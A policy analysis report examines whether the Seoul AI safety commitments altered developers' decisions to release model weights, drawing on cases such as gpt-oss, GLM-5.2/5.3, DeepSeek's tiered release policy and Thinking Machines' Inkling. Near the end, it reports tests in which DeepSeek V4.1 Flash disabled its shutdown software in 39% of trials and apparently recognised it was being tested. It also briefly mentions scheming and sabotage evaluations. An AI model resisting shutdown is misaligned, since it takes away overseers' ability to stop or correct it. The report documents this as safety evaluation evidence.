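A record of an argument inside OpenAI would support the reply better, but none is public. Such a record might show that somebody proposed releasing gpt-oss in July without the extra tests and lost because a colleague pointed to the Seoul promise. It could also be an early draft of the April revision that removed the biology threshold, followed by a comment that the company had committed to keeping one.

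Comparing OpenAI with other companies can't show whether signing made a difference either. We would need to know whether developers that never signed abandoned their frameworks sooner, but METR found no such developer that had one. OpenAI had also made safety promises to the White House in 2023, so any sense of obligation to governments could have come from those promises rather than from Seoul. Signing may have added a little to the reasons for caution, but the older reasons were probably enough for a three-week delay.

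Since then, the law has given OpenAI another reason to keep its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). California had not yet passed its law when OpenAI delayed gpt-oss, so the law cannot explain that delay, but it makes it harder to credit the Seoul commitments for what OpenAI now does under the Preparedness Framework.

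### OpenAI's open weights after gpt-oss

In October 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, two models it had adapted from gpt-oss to classify content according to a written safety policy. People could already download gpt-oss, so the release raised few new questions about dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss. In 2026, a user asked for a "GPT-OSS-2" in a forum thread called *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models* and complained that there had been no open weights since August 2025. The user overlooked gpt-oss-safeguard but seems to have been right about general-purpose models. OpenAI's list of releases for 22 September to 4 November 2026 includes several new GPT-6 models and an image generator, but no downloadable language model.

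There is no public sign that OpenAI planned a successor to gpt-oss and then withheld it because of a threshold. CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns, but nothing suggests that OpenAI had meant to publish that model's weights. OpenAI may have lost interest in open models for commercial reasons, or it may be preparing one that it has not announced.

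OpenAI released both gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard under the April 2025 version of the framework. It still linked to that version on 1 September 2026 in *Path to Astra*, which announced that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* had already reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, because the company's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds.

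The test results from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI would decide about a new open model. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete a simulated network attack unaided. Thirteen months later, OpenAI believed that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might eventually reach High, and that developers would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from retraining a model for certain tasks.

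Rival open models have also improved, so OpenAI could more easily argue that a strong new release would add little to the existing risk. However, its High threshold does not depend on what other models can do, so a model that only matched those rivals might still cross it. OpenAI did not have to choose between the two standards in 2025 because gpt-oss met both.

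## When signatories released weights, before and after they had thresholds

Meta and OpenAI have publicly given safety reasons for holding back weights. Most other signatories have published open models without saying much about danger. No public evidence shows that any of the fifteen major releases listed below had reached its developer's own threshold. Only the Chinese developer Zhipu openly delayed one of these releases for safety, and it had not published a threshold.

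### Fifteen releases since the summit

The table leaves out gpt-oss, the Muse models and many smaller versions. Its third column describes the situation on the day of release. It is based on when each company published its framework, METR's list and, for Zhipu in 2026, evidence that the Future of Life Institute collected until early June. A dash means the company had no published capability threshold to compare the model with.

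| Model | Weights published | Framework in force | Published result against a threshold | Withheld, delayed or modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (Google) | June 2024 | Yes | None known | No sign |
| Nemotron-4 340B (NVIDIA) | June 2024 | No | – | No sign |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | July 2024 | No | – | No sign |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | January 2025 | No | – | Weights about a month after launch |
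| MiniMax-01 (MiniMax) | January 2025 | No | – | No sign |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | March 2025 | Yes | None known | No sign |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | Yes | None known | Largest model, Behemoth, never published |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | April 2025 | Yes | None known | No sign |
| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu) | July 2025 | No | – | No sign |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | August 2025 | Yes | None known | Weights about a year after launch |
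| MiniMax-M2 (MiniMax) | October 2025 | No | – | No sign |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | December 2025 | No | – | No sign |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (NVIDIA) | December 2025 | Yes, without capability thresholds | – | No sign |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | June 2026 | No | – | No sign |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | August 2026 | None known | – | Delayed for safety tests; licence restricts some large companies |

Ten of these models came from companies that had no published capability threshold at the time, so there was none for the models to cross, however capable they were. NVIDIA and MiniMax were not yet on the list of signatories when they published Nemotron-4 340B and MiniMax-01, so those two releases only show how the companies behaved before they signed. Mistral's lack of a threshold doesn't look like an oversight. The Future of Life Institute writes that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of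 frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them.

The other five are Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 4, Phi-4-reasoning and Grok-2. Their developers had thresholds, but a threshold is tested only when a model reaches it, because the company must then either withhold the weights or break its own rule. As far as outsiders can tell, none of the five reached its threshold. Google had its thresholds before the summit, so only Llama 4, Phi-4-reasoning and Grok-2 could have tested a threshold that came from the Seoul commitments.

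### Why the models with thresholds were easy cases

These three models were unlikely to reach any reasonable threshold. Phi-4-reasoning has 14 billion parameters, a small fraction of what the strongest models have. Grok-2 was a year old when xAI published its weights, and xAI had already launched two newer generations. Llama 4 Maverick was far weaker than Muse Spark in virology, and Meta's first framework was so narrow that it may not have applied to Llama 4.

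Google's Gemma models fit the same pattern. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion parameters. Google tested it for knowledge that could help someone make hazardous substances and reported low risk, but did not publish a comparison with the thresholds in its framework.

Microsoft, Google and xAI all sell access to stronger models than the ones they give away. This protects their revenue, and it also keeps the public from downloading their most dangerous models. A threshold for open weights has little effect on what such a company releases, because it already withholds, for commercial reasons, the models that might reach the threshold. Google was doing this before the summit, when it published the first Gemma models and kept Gemini on its own servers.

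Meta and Microsoft each have a release in the table from before they had thresholds and one from after, and neither company's releases show a visible change. Meta published Llama 3.1 without a framework and Llama 4 two months after adopting one. Microsoft published Phi-4 in January 2025, then its framework, then Phi-4-reasoning at the end of April. Meta was already testing for dangerous uses before it had a framework. About seven months before it had a threshold, it reported in its paper on the Llama 3 models that it had compared people planning cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks with and without the model, and had found no significant benefit from using it.

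Companies often publish weights some time after launching a model, so a delay alone is not evidence of caution. Microsoft first offered Phi-4 on its own cloud platform and put the weights up for general download about a month later. xAI released Grok-2's weights a year after launching the model. Neither company gave a safety reason for the delay.

### GLM-5.2, a strong model without a threshold

Zhipu, now Z.ai, is a more interesting case because it releases the weights of its best models. It published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

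SaferAI, the non-profit that scored the companies' frameworks, tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology tasks, including offensive hacking and biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. SaferAI placed the model only a few months behind two leading closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

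The second finding probably matters less than the first, though it sounds worse. Refusals would mainly have hindered careless or unskilled users, because a determined attacker could have trained them away. Their absence is still some evidence of the developer's priorities, since refusal training is one of the few safeguards that a publisher of open weights can include.

CAISI's results on refusals were a little less stark. It found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow the model to help develop working attacks on software flaws, and that they block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. But GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick with clever wording than other Chinese open-weight models. The two evaluations used different questions, so they don't necessarily conflict.

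In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most detailed public account of GLM-5.2's hacking ability, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI looked for the closed model that performed about as well as it and counted the months between the two release dates. The table also includes CAISI's comparisons.

| Evaluator | Ability | Closed model with similar results | Its release | Lag |
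|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 months |

For the short tasks, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 problems, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest problems are suited to someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched the two closed models at every level of difficulty.

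To test long attacks, AISI built simulated computer networks. Attacking one of them requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. The networks also had no defenders. Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can hack, came to a similar view in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It put GLM-5.2 in the same range as GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 but found it less reliable, and the model solved none of Irregular's open-ended research problems.

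AISI estimated that a full attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model. It thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

Zhipu had no threshold for GLM-5.2 to exceed, but OpenAI's thresholds allow a rough comparison. In July 2025 OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as having reached its High threshold in biology. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind closed models from 2026, so it was probably at least as capable in biology as ChatGPT agent. The evaluators used different tests, though, and ChatGPT agent could use a web browser. Still, if Zhipu had adopted OpenAI's thresholds, it might well have had to withhold GLM-5.2 or find a safeguard that survives retraining.

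This is the clearest failure of the commitments in the table. Zhipu had promised to set a risk threshold and keep its models below it. Sixteen months after the deadline for its framework, it released one of the strongest open models in the world without having told the public what level of risk it would refuse to accept. As a result, outsiders can't show that Zhipu broke the central promise to keep its models below the threshold. In July, the Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu an F for risk assessment and told it to publish a full framework, though it credited the company with some useful arrangements for responding to incidents.

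### The eleven-day delay of GLM-5.3

Two months later, Zhipu did delay a release. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety and security controls. The company attributed the delay to the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

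Zhipu had partly created this problem. It made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, including on finding vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's ability to build exploits then rose more than Zhipu had intended. Its score on ExploitBench, which tests that ability, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, compared with 32.2% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws and confirm them, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly higher than Mythos 5. These are Zhipu's figures, and The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* notes that nobody had independently verified them at the time of the announcement.

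Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told The Standard that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay releasing open weights. He took the delay as a sign that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open models. Wagner is well placed to know, but he isn't a disinterested observer, because Concordia AI wrote a risk management framework for open-weight models with Zhipu.

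Zhipu released the weights on 25 August, eleven days after the announcement and three days earlier than planned, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The company is not known to have set an earlier date, so this was a delay only compared with releasing the weights at launch. But Zhipu itself attributed the delay to safety, which makes this one of the clearest cases among the signatories.

Zhipu announced the end date of its delay before it had finished testing, which suggests that the release did not really depend on the results. Under a threshold, a company releases the model only if the result is good enough, and nobody knows beforehand whether it will be. When OpenAI postponed gpt-oss for the second time, Altman said he didn't know how long the tests would take. Zhipu may privately have been willing to cancel the release if it found something alarming, but it did not say what result would have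 led it to cancel.

A fixed delay can still reduce harm if software maintainers fix flaws before attackers get the model, even though the published weights are just as capable. Zhipu gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 first, and said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in software including the Linux kernel. Eleven days is not much time to fix such flaws and get the fixes installed, since many organizations take longer than that to install an update.

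The new safeguards Zhipu described were systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring run on the company's servers, so only the training goes with the weights. Axios reports that Zhipu acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after the release. By 2 September people had downloaded the main version more than 94,000 times, by noze's count, and others had already published compressed versions that run on cheaper hardware.

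Zhipu also modified the release by changing the licence. GLM-5.2 came with the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The licence for GLM-5.3 is nearly the same, but companies that host models for others and have revenue above $10 billion in any twelve-month period must pass a security review by Zhipu before using the model commercially. Zhipu decides what the review covers. Zhipu describes the change in security terms, but it hardly affects attackers, because a criminal group running the model on rented machines would fall below the revenue threshold. The clause mainly gives Zhipu some control over the largest cloud companies, which could otherwise compete with it by selling access to its model.

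Zhipu's delay is hard to connect to the Seoul commitments. The company is not known to have mentioned them when it explained the delay, and it had ignored their deadline for a year and a half. Anthropic had set a more recent example by offering Mythos only to vetted organizations, and according to The Standard, Zhipu's announcement echoed Anthropic's language about that scheme. Zhipu's work with Concordia AI may also have made its staff more careful. Signing the commitments could in principle have led to that work, and so to the delay, even without a threshold, but there is no public evidence that it did.

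### Whether open models are falling further behind

If the commitments had made signatories hold back weights on a large scale, the best open models might have come out longer after the closed models they match. The three available estimates of this lag differ on its trend.

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures progress in AI, puts open models' lag in general ability at about three months up to October 2025 and about four months since January 2026. In cyber, by contrast, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which relies on outside data for this question, gives a range of four to eight months and says that the gap had narrowed over two years.

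A one-month change in Epoch AI's figure is too small to be strong evidence, because a single strong release or the choice of tests can move such an estimate. By Zhipu's own figures, for example, GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them. AISI also warns that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

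Even a clear trend would be difficult to interpret, because the lag depends on both open and closed developers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which make the leading closed models, all signed the commitments. If signing made them launch models later, the lag would get shorter and open models would seem to catch up faster. A longer lag could mean that open developers had become more careful or that closed developers had sped up.

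The lag also depends only on the best open model, and many of the leading open models come from companies that never signed. A signatory that withholds its weights can therefore lengthen the lag only until someone else releases a model as good. AISI's results allow a rough estimate of this effect for GLM-5.2. If Zhipu had withheld it in June 2026, the best open model in AISI's comparison would have been V4-Pro, from the non-signatory DeepSeek, and the lag on the short tasks would have been five months instead of four. The lag on the long simulated attacks would have grown more, because V4-Pro did worse on them than a closed model released seven months before it.

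Withholding GLM-5.2 would have kept its level of hacking ability from the public for only about six weeks. Moonshot AI, which has not signed either, had announced that it would release the weights of Kimi K3 at the end of July, about six weeks after GLM-5.2 came out. The Decoder reported that British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with them.

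GLM-5.3 was a better candidate for withholding because it scored far above Kimi K3 at building exploits. Zhipu's decision made a real difference to how capable an exploit-building model people could download, at least until another open developer caught up. A published threshold would have been most useful for this decision, but Zhipu still didn't have one.

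## What companies that did not sign have done, and other causes of caution

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, published a rule on when it may release a model's weights. Most signatories have no rule as explicit. Developers that did not sign are the closest thing to a comparison group, because whatever made them more careful could also have made signatories more careful.

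### DeepSeek's rule for releasing weights

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. The fullest account of the policy is 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. DeepSeek assesses a release of weights separately from access through its website or its interface for developers, because the filters on its servers don't go with a downloaded copy. It promises to run tests in all four areas, without those filters, on every model whose weights it plans to release.

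The Seoul text has no equivalent of this requirement. But the requirement on its own is weaker than the test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, because a model without server-side filters still has the refusals it learned in training, and OpenAI had trained those away as well.

DeepSeek tests what a model tends to do, as well as what it can do and how well the mitigations work, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). It distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to.

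The results place the model at one of three levels in each area. The table combines the accounts from 刘 and IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. A "red line" is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable.

| Level | How the model compares with others | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights | Ethics committee must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | A pass in the applicable safety tests | No |
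| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but behind the frontier | A red-line analysis, strict mitigations, tests without server-side filters, and consideration of a staged release | Yes |
| L3 | At least as strong as the frontier models | A red-line analysis that finds a sufficient margin between the residual risk and the red line | Yes |

The default at L3 is to keep the weights private. Under DeepSeek's English wording, quoted in *DeepSeek May Stop Open-Sourcing Its Most Powerful AI Models Over Safety Fears* (Faisal, 2026), a release may not go ahead unless the analysis "concludes with an internally documented margin of safety". If DeepSeek finds the risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

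The committee has at least seven members, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek invites outside experts when it thinks it needs them. Some members will presumably want to release the model, and DeepSeek only has to record the margin of safety internally. Outsiders could see that DeepSeek had published an L3 model but could not check why it thought that was safe.

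DeepSeek still argues that open weights help research and strengthen society's defences, and it wrote that the question "is rarely whether to release, but through which channel and on what terms". No public evidence shows that it has yet withheld, delayed or modified a model under the new policy. 刘 doubts that companies will always follow such rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

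### Levels that move with other companies' models

DeepSeek sets its levels by comparison with other models, so they shift whenever somebody releases a better one. If a rival publishes weights that are dangerously good at hacking, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model falls into L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. It must still pass the applicable safety tests, but these might not catch the problem. DeepSeek's own releases have the same effect, since an L2 model becomes part of the standard for later ones as soon as its weights are public. Bengio and colleagues warned that risk can gradually accumulate in this way when companies judge only marginal risk.

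Whether a model reaches L3 depends on how it compares with the frontier, which Chinese developers seldom reach. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them about six to seven months behind the United States. If that estimate is right, a DeepSeek model would rarely reach L3 in general ability. But the policy applies to each area separately, so a model that trails overall could still reach L3 in an area where it leads.

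Zhipu's GLM-5.3 shows how that might happen. By Zhipu's own figures, it was better than Kimi K3 at building exploits but well behind Anthropic's closed Mythos 5, which would make it L2. It scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws, which would make it L3. Under DeepSeek's rule, somebody would have had to decide which test counted, and on the stricter reading Zhipu could not have published the weights without documenting a margin of safety. The rule could therefore affect real releases, since by August 2026 a Chinese developer had already released a model that it might have stopped.

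### Thinking Machines and Inkling

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded the American company Thinking Machines in 2025, after the first sixteen companies had signed. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) explains how the company decided to publish the weights of two language models, Inkling and Inkling-Small.

Neither model was among the most capable, so Thinking Machines mainly asked whether releasing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It considered a reassuring answer necessary but not sufficient. It also looked at whether the models accept images and sound and whether people can adapt them more easily, because these features can make harm easier even when a model is no more knowledgeable than its rivals.

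The company tested the models in three ways:

- **Internal tests.** These covered weapons and hacking, including whether a model could put its knowledge to use, then a broad set of other misuses, and finally harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Both models performed in line with other open-weight models.
- **Outside testers.** Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.
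- **Hostile fine-tuning.** The company retrained the models to estimate the worst that somebody else could make of them.

It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. There is no public sign that the tests delayed either model or altered its weights, so the release resembles the easy cases among the signatories. The tests were more thorough than any that most signatories have reported for an open model.

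Thinking Machines proposes releasing more capable models in stages. A company could begin with monitored access through its own servers, let customers fine-tune the model there, and give vetted defenders early access. It would widen access only when the evidence supported it. This gives defenders time to find and patch weaknesses, though each stage also admits more people who might misuse the model. Thinking Machines adds that the stages have to move quickly, or defenders will be learning from an outdated model.

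Thinking Machines' testing closely resembles OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss, which also combined hostile retraining with a comparison against rival open models. OpenAI had published its method a year earlier, and Thinking Machines has a founder who came from OpenAI. This suggests that careful testing can spread through staff and published papers to companies that did not sign the Seoul commitments.

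### Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot

Faisal reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have also recently disclosed measures against misuse of their models, but does not describe the measures. They could be thresholds for releasing weights, or filters and account checks, which would not affect a downloaded copy. The Future of Life Institute had found no safety framework at Alibaba Cloud as late as June 2026.

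No public evidence shows that any of these measures changed a release. Moonshot had announced before the end of July that it would publish Kimi K3, and by mid-August *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) included it among the openly distributed models.

Among non-signatories, then, only DeepSeek has a known rule that could stop a release of weights, and it has not visibly used it.

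### What the comparison can show

DeepSeek adopted its rule without signing the Seoul commitments, so by the end of 2026 other causes must have been enough to produce such a rule in at least one company. Signatories faced many of the same causes, so when one of them wrote or followed a similar rule in 2026, its signature may well have had no effect.

The same comparison suggests that the commitments made more difference in early 2025. DeepSeek published its policy almost 22 months after the deadline for the signatories' frameworks, which several signatories had met. If DeepSeek shows what an ambitious developer does when it hasn't signed, signing brought thresholds forward by a year or two. That is a generous estimate based on a single company in a different country. It also covers only when the thresholds appeared, and an early threshold has no effect until a model reaches it.

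The Seoul commitments may have influenced DeepSeek even though it did not sign them. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other companies signed China's own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, concluded that the Seoul commitments had probably inspired the Chinese ones directly, because the two share content and, in places, identical language. Under both, companies promise to test models for severe threats, be open about the models' abilities and limits, and assign responsibility for safety within the company. The organizers of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, although only Zhipu signed there.

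If that is right, Seoul also influenced DeepSeek, so comparing signatories with DeepSeek understates what Seoul achieved. The same spillover weakens a difference-in-differences estimate. But the Chinese text left out the most important part of the Seoul commitments. Singer points out that Seoul centred on red lines and what a company would do on reaching them, while the Chinese commitments did not. The Chinese text did include a provision, which Seoul lacks, on appropriate safety measures for open-source projects, but a company could meet it by adding some refusal training and still publish the model.

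DeepSeek then took about two more years to publish its own red lines. Its 2024 pledge could have led it to put in place the staff and procedures that later produced the policy. The pledge seems less likely to have been the immediate cause, given how much else happened in between.

### How to tell a spreading norm from a separate cause

Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) links the company's first framework to the promise it made in Seoul. This is good evidence that the promise led to the framework, since Meta could have presented the framework as its own idea. A comparable statement from DeepSeek would support the view that the norm spread to companies that did not sign.

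The wording of the policy suggests a different influence, the EU's rules on AI. DeepSeek uses the term "systemic risk", which is European law's term for severe risks from the most advanced models. The EU's Code of Practice lists almost the same four areas, but adds radiological and nuclear weapons to the chemical and biological ones. Under the Code, companies also include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The Seoul commitments refer to thresholds and "intolerable" risk but list no risk areas. Someone at DeepSeek had probably read the Code closely, though the similar wording doesn't prove that the Code motivated the policy.

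Dated drafts would be better evidence. A draft from early 2025, soon after the signatories published their frameworks, would favour the norm as the explanation, while one from autumn 2026 would favour more recent causes. Evidence from companies exposed to only one influence would also help. If a developer that sold its models only in China, beyond the reach of European law, adopted red lines shortly after its foreign rivals did, imitation would be a more likely explanation than European law.

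Even clear evidence that the norm spread would not show that *signing* mattered much to a particular company. If customers, staff and officials came to expect thresholds from every company, a signatory would have faced the same expectation had it not signed. The summit could then have had a large effect on the industry even if each signature had a small one. Comparing what happened with a world without Seoul may therefore suggest a larger effect than comparing it with a world in which only Meta had not signed.

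### Laws, events and money

Several other causes overlap with the commitments in time. The table compares when each began to have force with the decisions it could explain.

| Cause | When it began to have force | What it could explain | What it cannot explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Revised frameworks, and the terms of DeepSeek's policy | The frameworks of February 2025 |
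| California's Senate Bill 53 | January 2026 | Meta's rewrite of its framework in April 2026 and the testing of Muse Spark | Any decision in 2025 before the bill was in prospect, and probably DeepSeek's policy |
| Chinese policy on open models | No known ban on releasing weights so far | DeepSeek's policy and Zhipu's delay, as preparation for stricter rules | Decisions by American companies |
| Security alarms over new models | April 2026 | Zhipu's delay, Thinking Machines' method and DeepSeek's policy | The delay of gpt-oss |
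| Commercial interest | Throughout | Meta's closed launch of Muse Spark, and many open releases | Test results and safety rules, except as publicity |

#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was scheduled to gain the power to fine their developers a year later. Open models are exempt from some duties unless they pose systemic risk.

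The Code of Practice is voluntary, but the European Commission (2025) says developers can rely on its safety chapter to comply with the Act's rules on systemic risk. A company therefore has a legal reason to write a framework much like a Seoul one. METR (2025) has drafted a sample framework from the wording of the Code and California's law. One heading, "Similarly safe or safer models", covers comparisons with other models, which DeepSeek's three levels are also based on. A developer could follow such a template without looking at the Seoul text.

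European law does little to explain why OpenAI postponed gpt-oss, which it had planned to publish in July 2025 and published on 5 August. Models already on the market by 2 August had two more years to comply, so the law gave OpenAI a reason to keep to its July plan.

#### California's Senate Bill 53

This law required Meta to follow its published framework in its decisions about Muse Spark, including the high rating in April and the release of a later version's weights in October. California's penalties gave Meta a firmer reason to follow a written threshold in those decisions than a voluntary promise from 2024 did.

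The law may also have encouraged weaker thresholds, because it punishes a company for breaking its own rules but lets the company write most of them. Meta's instruction "Do not release" became legally risky in January, and Meta replaced it with "Deploy with mitigations" in April. Meta has not given the law as its reason, and it tightened other parts of the framework at the same time, so this is only a guess.

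The framework duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Thinking Machines was less than two years old when it released Inkling and was probably well below that, so its tests look voluntary.

#### Chinese policy on open models

Webster thinks the Chinese government has not decided how far to allow open weights. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, and also for better measures against loss of control. The government could stop a Chinese company from publishing a model but did not stop DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so Webster infers that officials did not consider those releases an unacceptable risk.

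He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because the state already watches domestic platforms closely and the strongest models need very expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests would be more likely to change them. 聯合新聞網's *陸開源AI拓展海外市場 北京憂「數據投毒」等風險*, which relays reporting by the New York Times, describes officials' worries about hackers, fraudsters and terrorists. It quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks Beijing would never allow unrestricted public access to models that really had such dangerous abilities.

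A Chinese developer that expects a crackdown has good reason to write its own rules first, because doing so might persuade officials that a ban is unnecessary, or at least shape the rules that follow. The industry alliance behind the 2024 commitments works under the guidance of China's industry ministry, and Singer notes that the alliance's earlier recommendations became the basis for regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. These government ties give a pledge made through the alliance more weight in China than its voluntary form suggests.

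This probably explains DeepSeek's policy better than the Seoul commitments do, and it could also explain Zhipu's eleven-day delay in August. Neither company has confirmed it.

#### The security alarms of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and had written working exploits without human guidance. Three months later, Thinking Machines used this example to explain why it would not release weights indiscriminately. Experts at a cybersecurity conference in Beijing cited Mythos as a reason China was more exposed to attack than ever. Zhipu's announcement of its delay in August echoed Anthropic's language.

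This is the most convincing competing cause for the second half of 2026, because the companies mention it or give similar reasons when explaining their decisions. It came too late to explain much about Muse Spark's closed launch on 8 April, and Meta's high rating for that model did not concern cyberattacks.

*DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, in The Straits Times, describes tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, published in October. After a warning that shutdown was near, the model disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of trials. The figure fell to 2% when testers explicitly told the model to allow shutdown, and the model often seemed to recognize that it was in a test. About six weeks later, DeepSeek listed loss of control among the four risks in its policy. The policy may already have been in draft, but if anything the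 results made that item easier to justify.

American companies were slowing down at the same time. 刘 reports that OpenAI said in November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Both companies had signed in Seoul, but these delays affected closed models, and the companies had more immediate reasons for caution than a promise from 2024. DeepSeek had their recent example when it published its policy.

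#### Commercial interest

Commercial motives did not begin on a particular date, and they can lead a company either to release weights or to withhold them. They were probably enough reason for Meta to keep the first Muse Spark weights closed. For Chinese start-ups, they have mostly favoured openness. Webster explains that open models attract investors and talent, and that a company short of chips can't easily serve many users itself. If customers run the model on their own machines, the company can keep more of its chips for training.

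Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that Baidu, a large Chinese technology company, followed a closed strategy before it began publishing the weights of some of its flagship models. By then, DeepSeek and Alibaba had already won users with open releases. A company's history of closed weights is therefore poor evidence of caution, whether or not it signed the Seoul commitments.

The same motive could one day lead DeepSeek to use its policy as an excuse. Once its best models rival the American ones, DeepSeek could earn more by selling access to them than by giving the weights away, and L3 applies to exactly those models. If DeepSeek then withholds a model's weights and cites the red-line analysis, only the internally documented margin of safety would show whether risk was the reason.
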